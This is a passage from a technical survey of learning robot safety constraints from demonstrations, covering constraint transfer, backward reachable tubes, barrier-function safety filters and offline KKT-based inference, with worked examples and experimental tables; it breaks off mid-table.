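#### Safety in a new environment

To study transfer, Yue and colleagues assume that some state-action pairs would earn more than the expert's choice in both the old environment and the new one. These pairs must be forbidden in both, or the experts would have used them. They prove that, under a hard constraint, any cost function consistent with the expert stops the robot from using any of these pairs, whatever the new reward and transition probabilities. The guarantee does not cover a dangerous shortcut that offered no advantage during the demonstrations.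 The expert's avoidance of it is not evidence of a constraint, so the learned cost may permit it.

A second theorem shows that a reward correction fails if a change of environment raises the long-run value of a forbidden action, relative to every alternative, by more than the margin that the correction left. In Yue and colleagues' example, a robot crosses a small grid to a goal worth 10, and the direct path goes through a forbidden cell. A correction of $-3$ on that cell gives the direct path a value of 1.9 and the detour 2.4, so the robot takes the detour. When the goal is worth 20 and some moves become unreliable, the direct path is worth 6.8 and the detour 4.0, so the robot goes through the forbidden cell. Raising the goal's reward to just over 12 would cause the same failure even if every move stayed reliable.

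A much larger penalty would still have worked after the change. If every reward lies between 0 and $R$, no policy can gain more than $R/(1-\gamma)$ from any step onwards, so a penalty above this amount makes a forbidden action unprofitable under every such reward. For rewards up to 20 in this grid, that means a penalty of about 67, whereas the demonstrations require only about 2.5. Maximum-entropy IRL tends to learn a penalty larger than 2.5, because the probability that its policy takes the forbidden action never reaches zero and the algorithm keeps raising the penalty. The safety margin then depends on when training stops.

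The case for ICRL is weaker when constraints are soft. Yue and colleagues conclude that new transition probabilities can then make both ICRL and the reward correction unsafe, though only the reward correction is also vulnerable to new rewards. In their example, leaving discounting aside, entering a cell has a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.8. A learned cost of 0.85 is enough to rule out a route that always enters the cell. If the new environment diverts the robot from the cell 10% of the time, the route's learned cost falls to 0.765, which is within budget, but its true cost is 0.9, which exceeds the budget.

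This example considers only policies that always take the same route. A policy that chooses between routes at random could exceed the true limit even in the original environment, because the learned cost would allow it to enter the cell 94% of the time, whereas the true limit is 80%. A soft constraint therefore needs an accurate cost function, not just one that explains the expert's route.

#### Tests of transfer

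Yue and colleagues tested the theory on four grids of 49 cells. To make the new environments, they raised the share of random moves from 5% to 10% and the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15. Reward correction learned faster than ICRL in the original environments but was unsafe in all four new ones. The ICRL policies reached zero cost and earned about as much reward as the expert.

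They then gave one grid a soft constraint and changed only the goal's reward. The correction remained safe at rewards of 1, 1.2 and 1.4 but was unsafe at 1.6 and above. The ICRL cost function was safe at every reward they tried, up to 2.

A test on HalfCheetah gave a similar result. The new environment multiplied rewards by 1.1 and added a little noise to the robot's observations. Reward correction again learned faster at first, but it no longer prevented violations after the change. The ICRL constraint transferred better. This test used only three random seeds and ran Hugessen and colleagues' method without their improvements.

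#### Reward in a new environment

A robot could stay safe in a new environment by doing only what the expert had done, so Yue and colleagues also bound the reward lost under a transferred hard constraint. They assume an entropy bonus, the same true constraint in both environments, and policies that spend at least a minimum share of time in every permitted state. The loss is small if the old and new transition probabilities are similar and the learned cost already works well for the new reward under the old transition probabilities. However, the constants make the bound very loose. One factor is $e^{200}$ when $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalised rewards are at most 1 in absolute value, and the entropy weight is 1.

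### Turning a penalty back into a constraint

Hugessen and colleagues propose a way to combine easier learning with safe transfer. Their method learns the ICRL cost function up to a constant factor, and they suggest reusing the learned function as a constraint in the new task, with a new multiplier. Yue and colleagues don't test this proposal in their experiments, because they add the learned correction to the new reward unchanged.

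Liu and colleagues doubt that the conversion saves any work. IRL recovers $r - \lambda^* c$, and separating out $c$ requires the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$. Finding $\lambda^*$ is equivalent to solving the original constrained problem, which the conversion was meant to avoid. They still consider the idea worth pursuing.

This objection seems too strong, because the scale of a cost function doesn't matter if the budget is scaled with it. In the arm example, IRL learns a penalty of 0.90 for working. The expert works 75% of the time, so its average penalty is 0.675, which can serve as the budget. The constraint $0.90\,p \le 0.675$ is equivalent to the original limit of $p \le 0.75$, so the designer can recover that limit without knowing the multiplier. When the reward for working doubles, a primal-dual method raises the total penalty to 2.90 by multiplying the learned function by about 3.2.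 The conversion is even simpler for a hard constraint, because the budget is zero and any action with a positive penalty is forbidden.

The conversion works only if the learned function penalises the right things. IRL could also explain the expert's choice between Liu and colleagues' two routes by giving the safe route a bonus of 1.5. With the expert's average as the budget, the converted constraint would then require the robot to collect this bonus every time, which would forbid any third route, even a safe one. This is partly why Hugessen and colleagues want costs to be positive. A positive cost can discourage the robot from visiting places but can't reward it for copying the expert.

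Converting the penalty into a constraint takes the primal-dual loop out of the learning stage, where an ICRL algorithm would rerun it each time it revised the constraint. The robot still needs the loop to find a multiplier for each new task.

### Choosing between them

For one fixed task in an unchanging environment, a learned penalty is usually the better choice because it is easier to train and did at least as well as ICRL in Hugessen and colleagues' tests. The exception is a soft constraint under which the best policy is random. In Lindner and colleagues' two-action example, IRL has to give both actions the same reward to explain a policy that picks each equally often. Always taking action A is then also optimal, even though it violates the constraint. An entropy bonus solves this by making the even split the only optimal policy.

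If the reward will change, as it does when a household robot gets a new chore, the robot should enforce a constraint and recompute the multiplier for each task. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour likewise accept that a penalty can teach safety implicitly, but consider explicit safety constraints essential for transferring rewards to new tasks efficiently. The constraint could also be a converted IRL penalty, because how the robot uses the constraint matters more than how it learned it.

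Constraints and penalties are harder to transfer to new dynamics. A learned hard constraint still prevents the violations that would have earned more reward in both environments, but a soft one may not, and a fixed penalty is the least reliable. Demonstrations from several environments may help, since earlier work showed that rewards can transfer if those environments differ enough. Villin and colleagues add a guarantee on how many demonstrations this takes for any new dynamics, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available. These results concern rewards, and learned constraints may have a further problem. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), ICRL learns the set of states from which the robot can no longer avoid failure. That set depends on how the robot moves, so a constraint learned on one robot could be wrong for a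 heavier or faster one.

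## States that are unsafe and states from which failure is inevitable

A car travelling at 10 m/s towards a wall needs 10 m to stop if it can decelerate at 5 m/s², and 20 m if it can decelerate at only 2.5 m/s². Safe drivers of cars with these different brakes therefore avoid different states in front of the same wall. A constraint learned from the driver with weaker brakes would forbid travelling at 10 m/s anywhere in the last 20 m, although the wall is the only obstacle.

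### Failure sets and backward reachable tubes

The failure set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the states in which a failure has already happened, such as the car being in contact with the wall. The backward reachable tube contains the states from which the robot can no longer avoid reaching the failure set. Since wind or a slippery floor may also push the robot, the usual definition assumes the worst disturbance:

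$$\text{BRT}(\mathcal{F}) = \{s_0 : \text{for every control policy, some disturbance drives the robot from } s_0 \text{ into } \mathcal{F}\}.$$

The tube includes the failure set. For a car at distance $d$ from the wall, with speed $v$ and maximum deceleration $a$, the tube consists of the states where $d < v^2/2a$. Doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance, so at 20 m/s the two cars need 40 m and 80 m to stop. The failure set depends only on where the wall is, but the tube also depends on the brakes.

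Robot motion planners have long used the same idea. *Inevitable collision states* defines such states by the dynamics of both the robot and the obstacles, which may be moving. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. Most of the cave is empty air, but all of it can belong to the region because the plane can't stop or turn round. For a robot without momentum or drift, the region is just the obstacle.

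Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the tube numerically when the failure set and the dynamics are known. It treats control and disturbance as opponents in a game and calculates, for each state, how close the robot will come to failure if both play optimally. For the braking car this value is $d - v^2/2a$, the distance left after an emergency stop, and the tube is the set of states where the value is negative. The calculation usually needs a grid over all the state variables. With 200 points per variable, the grid has 8 million points for three variables and 64 trillion for six.

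### Why exact constraint learning returns the tube

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, by Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), examines whether ICRL recovers the failure set or the backward reachable tube. An expert who must never enter the failure set also has to stay out of the tube, because failure would follow. An expert who must never enter the tube also stays out of the failure set, because it is part of the tube. Both rules therefore allow the same policies and have the same optimal ones, whatever the reward, so safe demonstrations can't show which rule the expert was following. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) had already used this fact to show that forcing a robot to stay out of the tube leaves its set of feasible solutions unchanged.

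The demonstrations fit both sets equally well, but Qadri and colleagues prove that an exact, entropy-regularised version of ICRL returns the tube after a single round:

1. The algorithm starts with no constraint. Because of the entropy bonus, its policy visits every state with some probability, including states in the tube.
2. The expert also maximises reward plus entropy, so it visits every state outside the tube with some probability. It never visits a state inside.
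3. The algorithm trains a classifier to tell the policy's states from the expert's. If the policy visits state $s$ with frequency $\rho(s)$ and the expert with frequency $\rho^E(s)$, the best possible score is
$$\hat{c}(s) = \log\frac{\rho(s)}{\rho^E(s)}.$$
4. This score is infinite where the expert never goes and finite everywhere else, so the states with an infinite score are exactly the tube.

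This result depends on how the algorithm chooses between constraints that fit the demonstrations. The likelihood that Scobee and Sastry maximise is the same for the failure set and the tube if every trajectory that enters the tube goes on to fail, because forbidding either set rules out the same trajectories. A method that breaks ties in favour of the smaller constraint would then choose the failure set.

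### How far the premises hold

Real experts rarely visit every safe state, and the classifier also gives an infinite score to the safe states they don't visit. Pooling data from several tasks helps, as it did in the multi-task game. Qadri and colleagues show that the theorem still holds for the pooled data if all the tasks have the same states, dynamics and constraint.

The classifier also has to distinguish states the expert never visits from states it rarely visits. If the policy spends 2% of its time in a state and the expert spends one step in a million there, the exact score is 9.9. This is finite, so the state counts as safe. But a few hundred demonstrations would probably contain no visit to that state, and the learned constraint would forbid it.

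Shared dynamics matter because a state that is safe for one robot can make failure inevitable for another. If the recordings mix cars with strong and weak brakes, they include cars travelling at 10 m/s only 11 m from the wall. The learned set is then the tube of the car with strong brakes, which is too small for the driver of a car with weak brakes to be warned in time.

Two further conditions must hold. First, the expert must guard against the worst disturbance the definition allows. Drivers on a bridge who prepare only for ordinary gusts will sometimes enter states where the strongest possible gust would cause a crash, so their recordings make part of the tube look safe. Second, episodes must last long enough for failure to happen. A car travelling at 10 m/s only 5 m from a wall will hit it in about 0.6 seconds even under full braking, but an episode that ends sooner will contain no violation.

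### A test with two simulated robots

Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car-like robot whose state is its position and heading. It had to drive between pairs of points without touching a circular obstacle of radius 1. It had an agile version and a sluggish version, both of which moved forward at 0.6 by default. The agile version's controller could change its speed by up to 1.5 and turn it at up to 1.5, while both limits were 0.7 for the sluggish version. A disturbance could push either version at up to 0.6 along each axis.

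The tubes differ because the robots can reverse at different speeds. The agile robot can reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest diagonal push of 0.85, so when it faces the obstacle it can back up fast enough to avoid being pushed into it. The sluggish robot can reverse at only 0.1, so it has to turn away early, or a strong enough push will force it into the obstacle.

The researchers trained experts with access to the obstacle's location and collected about 200 demonstrations for each robot. They then ran the multi-task algorithm for five rounds, using a large fixed penalty for violations instead of a primal-dual method. For comparison, they computed the true tubes on a grid of 8 million points. The sluggish robot had the larger tube, and maps of the learned constraints looked similar to the computed tubes for both robots.

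The numerical evidence is less clear. The paper plots accuracy, precision and recall averaged over three random seeds, but the caption describes the scores as a comparison with the true failure set, not with the tube. If the caption is right, the scores don't measure how well the algorithm recovered the tube, and the evidence for that is mainly visual. Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors to gaps in the demonstrations. They limited the number of tasks because a separate policy had to be trained for each one.

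They also suggest that earlier work overlooked the tube because it often used agile systems, for which the tube and the failure set are nearly the same. For example, an agent in a grid world where every move goes as intended can always turn away at the last moment.

### Using the constraint on another robot

The two cars show what happens when one robot uses a constraint learned from another, if its policy obeys the constraint exactly and plans its whole trajectory:

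| Constraint learned from | Car that uses it | Where it must brake at 10 m/s | Where it needs to brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| car with strong brakes | car with weak brakes | 20 m | 20 m |
| car with weak brakes | car with strong brakes | 20 m | 10 m |

In the first row, the learned constraint forbids driving at 10 m/s only within 10 m of the wall, but the car with weak brakes has to start slowing down at 20 m because otherwise it would enter the forbidden set before it could stop. A constraint learned from an agile robot is therefore also right for a sluggish robot that plans ahead. In the second row, the car with strong brakes keeps twice the distance it needs, and it may have no permitted policy at all. For example, if it joins the road at 10 m/s, 15 m from the wall, it can stop safely but is already violating the constraint.

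Qadri and colleagues reach the same conclusions for these two cases. They also describe a third transfer, from a moderately agile robot to a sluggish one, as over-cautious, but this doesn't follow if the sluggish robot's actions are a subset of the other's. A sluggish robot outside its own tube can stay outside it forever, and the moderately agile robot's tube lies inside that tube, so the transferred constraint adds no further restriction. The first row of the table is an example, because the constraint transfers even if the strong brakes aren't perfect.

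An exactly learned tube always contains the failure set, so any robot that manages to stay outside it is safe. But a robot can still fail if it starts enforcing this constraint too late. If the car with weak brakes ignores the constraint until it reaches the boundary at 10 m and then brakes fully, it hits the wall at about 7 m/s.

The difference between the tube and the failure set also affects the bound that Yue and colleagues prove on the reward lost under new dynamics. One of the bound's two terms is the squared error in the learned cost function multiplied by a measure of how much the transition probabilities have changed. If the method learns the tube instead of the failure set, this error can be positive even with unlimited data.

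### Recovering the failure set

Qadri and colleagues compare the tube to a value function and the failure set to a reward function. The tube makes planning easier, but the failure set is easier to transfer. They suggest two ways to get closer to the failure set, but test neither.

One approach is to learn the constraint from features that don't depend on the dynamics. If the braking constraint can depend on position but not on speed, both drivers provide evidence that every position in front of the wall is safe, because both can drive up to the wall slowly. The algorithm then recovers the wall itself. But the designer has to know which features to leave out, and a constraint on position alone can't express a speed limit.

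The other is to collect demonstrations under several different dynamics, learn a constraint for each, and forbid only the states that all of them forbid. For the two cars, this intersection is the smaller tube, so the car with weak brakes adds nothing. The intersection is more useful when the robots have different strengths. For example, if one car brakes better and the other steers better, each can escape from some states where the other can't.

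Learning errors complicate this remedy. It correctly permits a safe state that one expert never visited if another constraint allows it, but it also permits a dangerous state if just one constraint misses it. If each of five constraints independently misses 2% of the failure set, their intersection misses nearly 10%.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) avoids the problem by using the dynamics explicitly. It generates trajectories that the robot could have followed and that score better on the task objective than the expert's, so each must contain at least one unsafe state. An integer programme then searches for sets of unsafe grid cells consistent with both the safe and the unsafe trajectories. The method recovers a guaranteed subset of the true constraint and generalises across dynamics, but it requires a model of the robot.

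### From a learned tube to a safety filter

Learning the tube is an advantage for the robot that provided the demonstrations. A safety filter checks each action that a controller proposes and, if the action would lead to failure, changes it as little as possible to prevent that. This requires information about when failure becomes unavoidable, as well as where the obstacles are.

Many filters use a control barrier function, a function $B$ of the state that is at least zero in a safe region and satisfies

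$$\dot{B}(s,u) + \alpha(B(s)) \ge 0 \quad \text{for at least one available control } u.$$

Here $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes under the control $u$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The condition lets the robot approach the boundary of the region, but more slowly the closer it gets. If the robot starts inside the region and always chooses a control that satisfies the condition, it never leaves.

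For the car with strong brakes, $B = d - v^2/10$ works. With $\alpha(B) = B$ and a speed of 10 m/s, the filter sets these limits:

| Distance to the wall | $B$ | Acceleration the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 | up to 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 | none |
| 15 m | 5 | must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 10 m | 0 | must brake at 5 m/s² |

The distance $d$ alone would not work as a barrier function. It shrinks at the car's current speed whatever acceleration the driver chooses at that moment, so close to the wall no acceleration can satisfy the condition.

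#### Training the filter from demonstrations

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, by Yang and Sibai (2025), trains a neural network as the barrier function without being told which states are unsafe. It requires the robot's dynamics, safe demonstrations and a reference controller that can do the task but ignores safety. The algorithm repeats three steps:

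1. Run the reference controller in simulation and use the current learned constraint to label the states it visits as safe or unsafe.
2. Train the barrier network to be positive on safe states and negative on unsafe ones, and to satisfy the barrier condition on transitions between safe states.
3. Run the reference controller with the new filter, compare the states it visits with the expert's, and update the constraint.

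The filtered controller replaces the policy in the inner problem. It finds each control by solving a small optimisation as the robot moves, so the algorithm doesn't have to train a policy by reinforcement learning. To save more time, Yang and Sibai replaced the barrier network with a search over a grid of controls in every round except the last.

They compared their filter with one trained on the true safety labels and with ROCBF, an earlier method that treats states at the edge of the expert's data as unsafe. Each table cell gives the collision rate and then the share of runs that reached the goal.

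| Simulated system | ROCBF | Learned constraint | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0%, 9.8% | 0%, 80.6% | 0%, 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0%, 95.0% | 0.2%, 99.8% | 0.6%, 99.4% |
| Car | 69.3%, 6.4% | 1.8%, 97.6% | 0.3%, 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 75.0%, 0% | 17.1%, 77.2% | 1.5%, 98.0% |

The learned labels were nearly as good as the true ones except on the quadrotor, which has six state variables and had only 60 demonstrations. The grid search caused part of the quadrotor's shortfall. Without the grid search, its collisions fell to 9.3% and its successes rose to 87.6%, but training took about 25% longer.

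The point robot and pendulum tests suited the method because the experts used the same reference controller as the learner, with a correct barrier function added. A human expert might take a different safe route, and the algorithm would then forbid safe states that the reference controller visits but the human does not. Even in these tests, the point robot's constraint covered distant areas that the experts never entered.

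Performance also depended heavily on the score above which a state counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai set this threshold separately for each system, between 0.3 and 0.6. With their regression, a threshold of 0.6 marks a state as unsafe if it appears at least four times as often in the learner's data as in the expert's. At 0.3, a ratio of about 1.9 is enough. Finally, a barrier function has a mathematical guarantee only if it satisfies its condition everywhere, and training a network on samples doesn't ensure this.

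#### Learning without actions or a reference controller

In *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) learn a barrier function without a reference controller or recordings of the expert's actions. The classifier in their adversarial imitation method scores each transition by how well it satisfies a barrier condition, so training the classifier also produces the barrier function.

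The method was trained in simulation with randomly placed obstacles and then run on a physical robot, with 20 trials for each version. Two standard imitation methods collided in 10 and 6 trials, and neither reached the goal. With the barrier condition, neither method collided, but the one that directly learns a policy reached the goal only once. The other, which plans ahead using the learned barrier, reached it 13 times. With zero collisions in 20 trials, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

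At first, training treats all the robot's own states as unsafe, including harmless ones. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier can become too cautious when the expert shows only a few of the valid ways to do the task.

#### Inferring an obstacle from a filter's corrections

An observer who knows how another robot's safety filter works can locate the obstacle itself. In *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the observer knows the action the robot intended, the action the filter substituted, the barrier condition, and the obstacle's shape and size. The direction of the correction shows which way the obstacle lies, and the barrier condition determines its distance.

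Suppose a robot on a line is set to move forward 1 m, but its filter allows only 0.76 m. The observer knows that the obstacle has a radius of 1 m and that the filter lets $B = (\text{distance to the centre})^2 - 1$ fall by at most half per step. The only obstacle position ahead of the robot that fits has its centre 3 m from where the robot started. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the position is always unique for obstacles of this kind, provided that the filter is actively correcting the robot and the robot can move in every relevant direction. If the filter is also keeping the robot in formation with others, several obstacle positions may explain the same correction, and the observer must use a starting guess to choose between them.

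## Learning constraints without unsafe exploration

The usual ICRL loop learns constraints by violating them, because each policy takes whatever shortcuts the constraint learned so far doesn't rule out. One of Kim and colleagues' tasks took 4 million simulated steps. A physical robot acting ten times a second would need more than four days of continuous running to match that, and it would violate the true constraint for part of that time.

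A simulator makes these violations harmless, but not every system has one. Anwar and colleagues give plant controllers as an example of systems for which even a rough simulator is hard to build, and suggest learning constraints from logged data alone.

### What an optimal trajectory reveals

Inverse optimal control needs no exploration, because an optimal demonstration already contains evidence of the limits that shaped it. Suppose a point on a line should stop as close as possible to a target at 10, with reward $-(x-10)^2$. The expert stops at 7. If the unknown constraint has the form $x \le \theta$, the Lagrangian to minimise is $(x-10)^2 + \lambda(x-\theta)$, and the KKT conditions give the following results:

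| Condition | Formula | Result at $x = 7$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | $2(x-10) + \lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 6$ |
| Feasibility | $x \le \theta$ and $\lambda \ge 0$ | $\theta \ge 7$ |
| Complementary slackness | $\lambda(x-\theta) = 0$ | $\theta = 7$ |

Because the expert stops short of the target, stationarity requires a constraint to offset the objective's gradient. Complementary slackness allows this only if the constraint is active, so a limit must exist at the point where the expert stops. If the expert had reached 10, the multiplier would be zero and $\theta$ could be any value of 10 or more.

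An ordinary planner knows $\theta$ and solves these equations for $x$ and $\lambda$. Inverse optimal control knows $x$ and solves them for $\theta$ and $\lambda$. For a whole trajectory, with a next-state function $s_{t+1} = f(s_t,a_t)$, stationarity becomes

$$\nabla_{s,a}\Big[-\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \sum_t \lambda_t\, c_\theta(s_t,a_t) + \sum_t \nu_t^\top\big(s_{t+1}-f(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big] = 0,$$

where $c_\theta \le 0$ means that an action is permitted. The multipliers $\nu_t$ belong to the equations of motion and can have either sign. The gradient includes the derivatives of $f$, which is why the method traditionally requires a formula for how the robot moves.

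In *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) solve these conditions with a mixed-integer linear programme, in which some unknowns are yes-or-no choices. The solver uses these choices to work out which side of a box the robot stays beyond, since staying beyond any one side is enough to avoid the box. The programme can also recover unknown parameters of the reward. Chou and colleagues applied it to a seven-jointed arm and a quadrotor.

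The solver can also classify positions the expert never visited. To test a position, it assumes the position is permitted and looks for a constraint that still satisfies every condition. If none exists, the position must be forbidden. A similar test can prove that a position is safe, and if neither test succeeds, the solver labels the position "unsure". These classifications are guaranteed only if the true constraint belongs to the family the designer chose and the demonstrations satisfy the KKT conditions.

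The demonstrations only have to be locally optimal, meaning that no small, allowed change would improve them. Such demonstrations are easier for a person to give but reveal less about the constraints. Suppose an expert wants to stop as close as possible to 10, but an interval with two unknown ends is forbidden. If a globally optimal expert stops at 7, everything between 7 and 13 must be forbidden, because any point there is closer to 10. If the expert is only locally optimal, the solver can infer that the near end of the interval is at 7, but not whether 9 is forbidden.

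Real demonstrations rarely satisfy the conditions exactly. If a second expert carelessly stops at 6.8, no single limit satisfies all the equations for both demonstrations. Chou and colleagues also give a version that minimises the total error in stationarity and complementary slackness while keeping every demonstration feasible. In this example it correctly returns 7. With only the careless demonstration it would return 6.8, which is too strict.

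*Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) shows that, for linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, two different points of contact are enough to locate a straight wall in a plane if the observer knows when the expert touched it. When the contact times are unknown, the paper's algorithm alternates between fitting the multipliers and fitting the constraint. Each step is a least-squares problem, which is easier to solve than an integer programme, but the alternation may converge to the wrong constraint.

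### Better trajectories as evidence

Trajectories that an expert could have taken but didn't are a second source of evidence. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019) extends the previous section's method, which treats trajectories that outperform the expert's as unsafe. The algorithm finds these trajectories without a robot having to carry them out. It starts from a demonstration, picks a random direction in the space of whole trajectories and moves a random distance along it, staying among trajectories that obey all the known limits and outperform the expert's.

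The argument can allow for an imperfect expert. If the expert's path may be up to 10% longer than the shortest safe one, only paths less than about 91% as long as the expert's are certain to be unsafe. But the sampler needs the exact reward and equations of motion, and finding better trajectories is itself a planning problem. The version that divides space into cells also needs exponentially more computation as the number of dimensions grows.

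### Learning from recorded data

Offline ICRL applies the same argument to recordings, without a model of the robot. In *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*, Quan, Xu and Liu (2024) present ICSDICE, an algorithm that looks for superior distributions, which are occupancy measures that earn more reward than the expert's. Liu and colleagues explain that, under a hard constraint, every superior distribution must include at least one forbidden state-action pair. ICSDICE estimates these distributions from a fixed dataset, with a penalty for moving away from the recorded behaviour. It also favours sparse constraints, so that they transfer better to new tasks.

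ICSDICE only works if the dataset contains violations. If every recorded state-action pair is permitted, any behaviour made up of those pairs is also permitted and can't earn more reward than an optimal expert. ICSDICE then has no superior distribution to learn from. Training causes no new violations, but someone must already have run a policy that violated the constraints.

OSIL, an offline method by Burnwal (2026), similarly needs recordings of risky behaviour, labelled as non-preferred. It uses them to train a cost model that estimates how likely an action is to belong to such behaviour. OSIL doesn't need a reward or a cost for each step. Recordings of past accidents might provide suitable data for cars, but no such recordings exist for a new kind of robot.

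### Imagining the violations

Zhang and colleagues replace the recorded violations with imagined ones. Their algorithm, counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), learns a constraint from the reward function and safe expert demonstrations alone:

1. Train a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action, using the expert's own transitions.
2. Take 24 consecutive steps of a demonstration, add random noise to the actions, and use the network to predict where the altered actions would lead. Do this 64 times for each stretch.
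3. Score each altered stretch by its discounted reward plus an estimate of the reward still to come from its final state. Keep the stretches that score higher than the expert's actions do in the same model.
4. Train a second network, the constraint, to be positive on average along the stretches that were kept, and to satisfy a version of the KKT conditions on the demonstrations.

In the point-on-a-line example, an altered action might move the point from 7 to 8 and raise its reward from −9 to −4. CF-KKT would keep this as evidence of a violation. The third step needs the estimate of future reward because a walking robot might gain reward by lunging forwards for 24 steps and then fall over. Without the estimate, CF-KKT would wrongly treat the lunge as a forbidden shortcut.

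#### Why a better stretch must break the rule

Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward the robot can still earn from state $s$ without breaking the constraint, or minus infinity if it can no longer avoid a violation. Suppose the expert is globally optimal, and let $G^E$ be the reward it earns from the start of the stretch onwards. Zhang and colleagues prove that any alternative of $H$ steps from the same state satisfies

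$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r(s_h,a_h) + \gamma^H V^*(s_H) > G^E \;\Longrightarrow\; c(s_h,a_h) > 0 \ \text{ for some } h < H.$$

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose every step of the alternative is permitted. If the alternative has no permitted continuation, its score is minus infinity and can't exceed the expert's. If it has one, the alternative followed by its best continuation is a permitted trajectory that earns more than the expert, which is impossible because the expert is optimal.

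The minus infinity also affects which set the method learns. A car heading too fast towards a wall is already in the backward reachable tube, but it hasn't yet failed. The exact rule rejects a stretch that ends in such a state, so it doesn't count the approach alone as a violation. But CF-KKT estimates future reward with a network that is trained on the returns of safe experts and never outputs minus infinity. The algorithm may keep such stretches, and so learn part of the tube as well as the failure set.

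The lemma also assumes exact dynamics. On the simulated robots, the noise has a standard deviation of 2, while actions must lie between −1 and 1. More than 60% of the altered motor commands therefore end up at one of the limits, often far from the prediction network's training data. Zhang and colleagues checked the result against the true constraints, which the algorithm is not given, and found that on five simulated robots, 92% to 100% of the stretches that CF-KKT kept contained a real violation.

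The lemma guarantees only that each stretch contains at least one forbidden state, so training on the average can also mark harmless states as forbidden. In the kept stretches, 75–100% of states were actually forbidden, depending on the robot. For HalfCheetah, whose constraint limits its position, none of the first predicted states violated it but 83% of the last ones did, because a change in actions takes time to move the body.

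#### What the KKT conditions add

The full KKT conditions link every time step to the next through the multipliers $\nu_t$. When Zhang and colleagues trained with them, the loss became infinite or undefined on two robots, and the reward collapsed on the other three. CF-KKT therefore treats each transition separately and keeps both multipliers within fixed bounds:

$$\tilde\lambda_t = 100\,\sigma\big(c(s_t,a_t)\big), \qquad \tilde\nu_t = 100\tanh(\eta_t).$$

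Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\eta_t$ is an adjustable parameter. The constraint's multiplier is about 0.7 when $c = -5$, well inside the permitted region, and 50 when $c = 0$. The loss penalises errors in stationarity and complementary slackness, as well as any expert step that the network marks as forbidden. It also penalises large values of $|c|$, so that the network can't satisfy the other conditions by placing every demonstration far from the boundary.

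Zhang and colleagues tested the two halves of the method separately. The first score below is the probability that the network ranks a random forbidden state above a random permitted one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The second score is the average error in the share of recorded transitions that the constraint permits.

| Training signal | Ranking score | Error in the share permitted |
|---|---|---|
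| Imagined violations only | 0.778 | 52.6 points |
| KKT conditions only | 0.564 | 23.2 points |
| Both | 0.749 | 12.3 points |

The constraint learned from imagined violations alone ranked states well but forbade every transition. The one learned from the KKT conditions alone ranked states little better than chance and usually permitted too much. Combining the two methods gave a more useful boundary, but the constraint was still too strict on all five robots.

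### How accurate the learned constraints are

CF-KKT's imagined violations aren't needed when the designer knows the form of the constraint and only one number is unknown. Zhang and colleagues solved the KKT conditions with an integer programme, as Chou and colleagues did, but used learned dynamics. They had one demonstration for each robot. For comparison, they gave ICSDICE the same form of constraint and additional suboptimal data on two robots.

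| Robot | Unknown number | True value | KKT estimate | ICSDICE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | squared radius of an obstacle | 0.04 | 0.0484 | not tested |
| Quadcopter | squared radius of an obstacle | 64 | 64 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah | lowest permitted position | −3 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| Ant | lowest permitted position | −3 | −2.05 | −3.99 |

All three errors in the KKT column make the constraint too strict. This follows from complementary slackness, which requires an active constraint to pass through the point where the expert came closest to the true boundary, and a safe expert never crosses that boundary. ICSDICE has no such protection, and its estimate for Ant wrongly allowed almost one unit of the forbidden region. Zhang and colleagues link the large KKT error for Ant to demonstrations that fit the KKT conditions poorly.

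They also prove that, under regularity conditions, a small error in the learned dynamics causes only a proportionally small error in the constraint. One condition is that any limit the expert reaches must also restrict its behaviour. If the limit in the point example were exactly at the target, a tiny error in the model could determine whether the algorithm detected a limit at all.

#### Mazes with unknown walls

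Zhang and colleagues used four simulated mazes to test whether CF-KKT could recover the shapes of forbidden regions without being given them. It received about 30,000 expert transitions per maze, and the other methods received another 7,000 that could include violations. The researchers scored each learned map by the area it shared with the true forbidden region, divided by the total area covered by either. CF-KKT averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE and 0.379 for SMODICE, an offline imitation method they adapted to produce a map. For two regions of equal size, a score of 0.707 means that 83% of each region overlaps the other, and 0.425 means 60%.

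The researchers set the threshold so that every method marked 15% of the maze as forbidden. The scores therefore measure how well each method located the walls, but not whether it could determine how much of the maze to forbid. When a planner used the learned maps, the robot was in a forbidden area for 4–9% of steps with CF-KKT and 14–21% with ICSDICE. Even with the true map, it was in a forbidden area for up to 6% of steps, because the controller cut across corners.

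#### Simulated robots

The hardest test used five robot tasks with 50,000 expert transitions each. ICSDICE also learned its constraint from 200,000 transitions from suboptimal policies. The table shows the number of steps that violated the constraints per 1,000-step episode, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Robot and hidden limit | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
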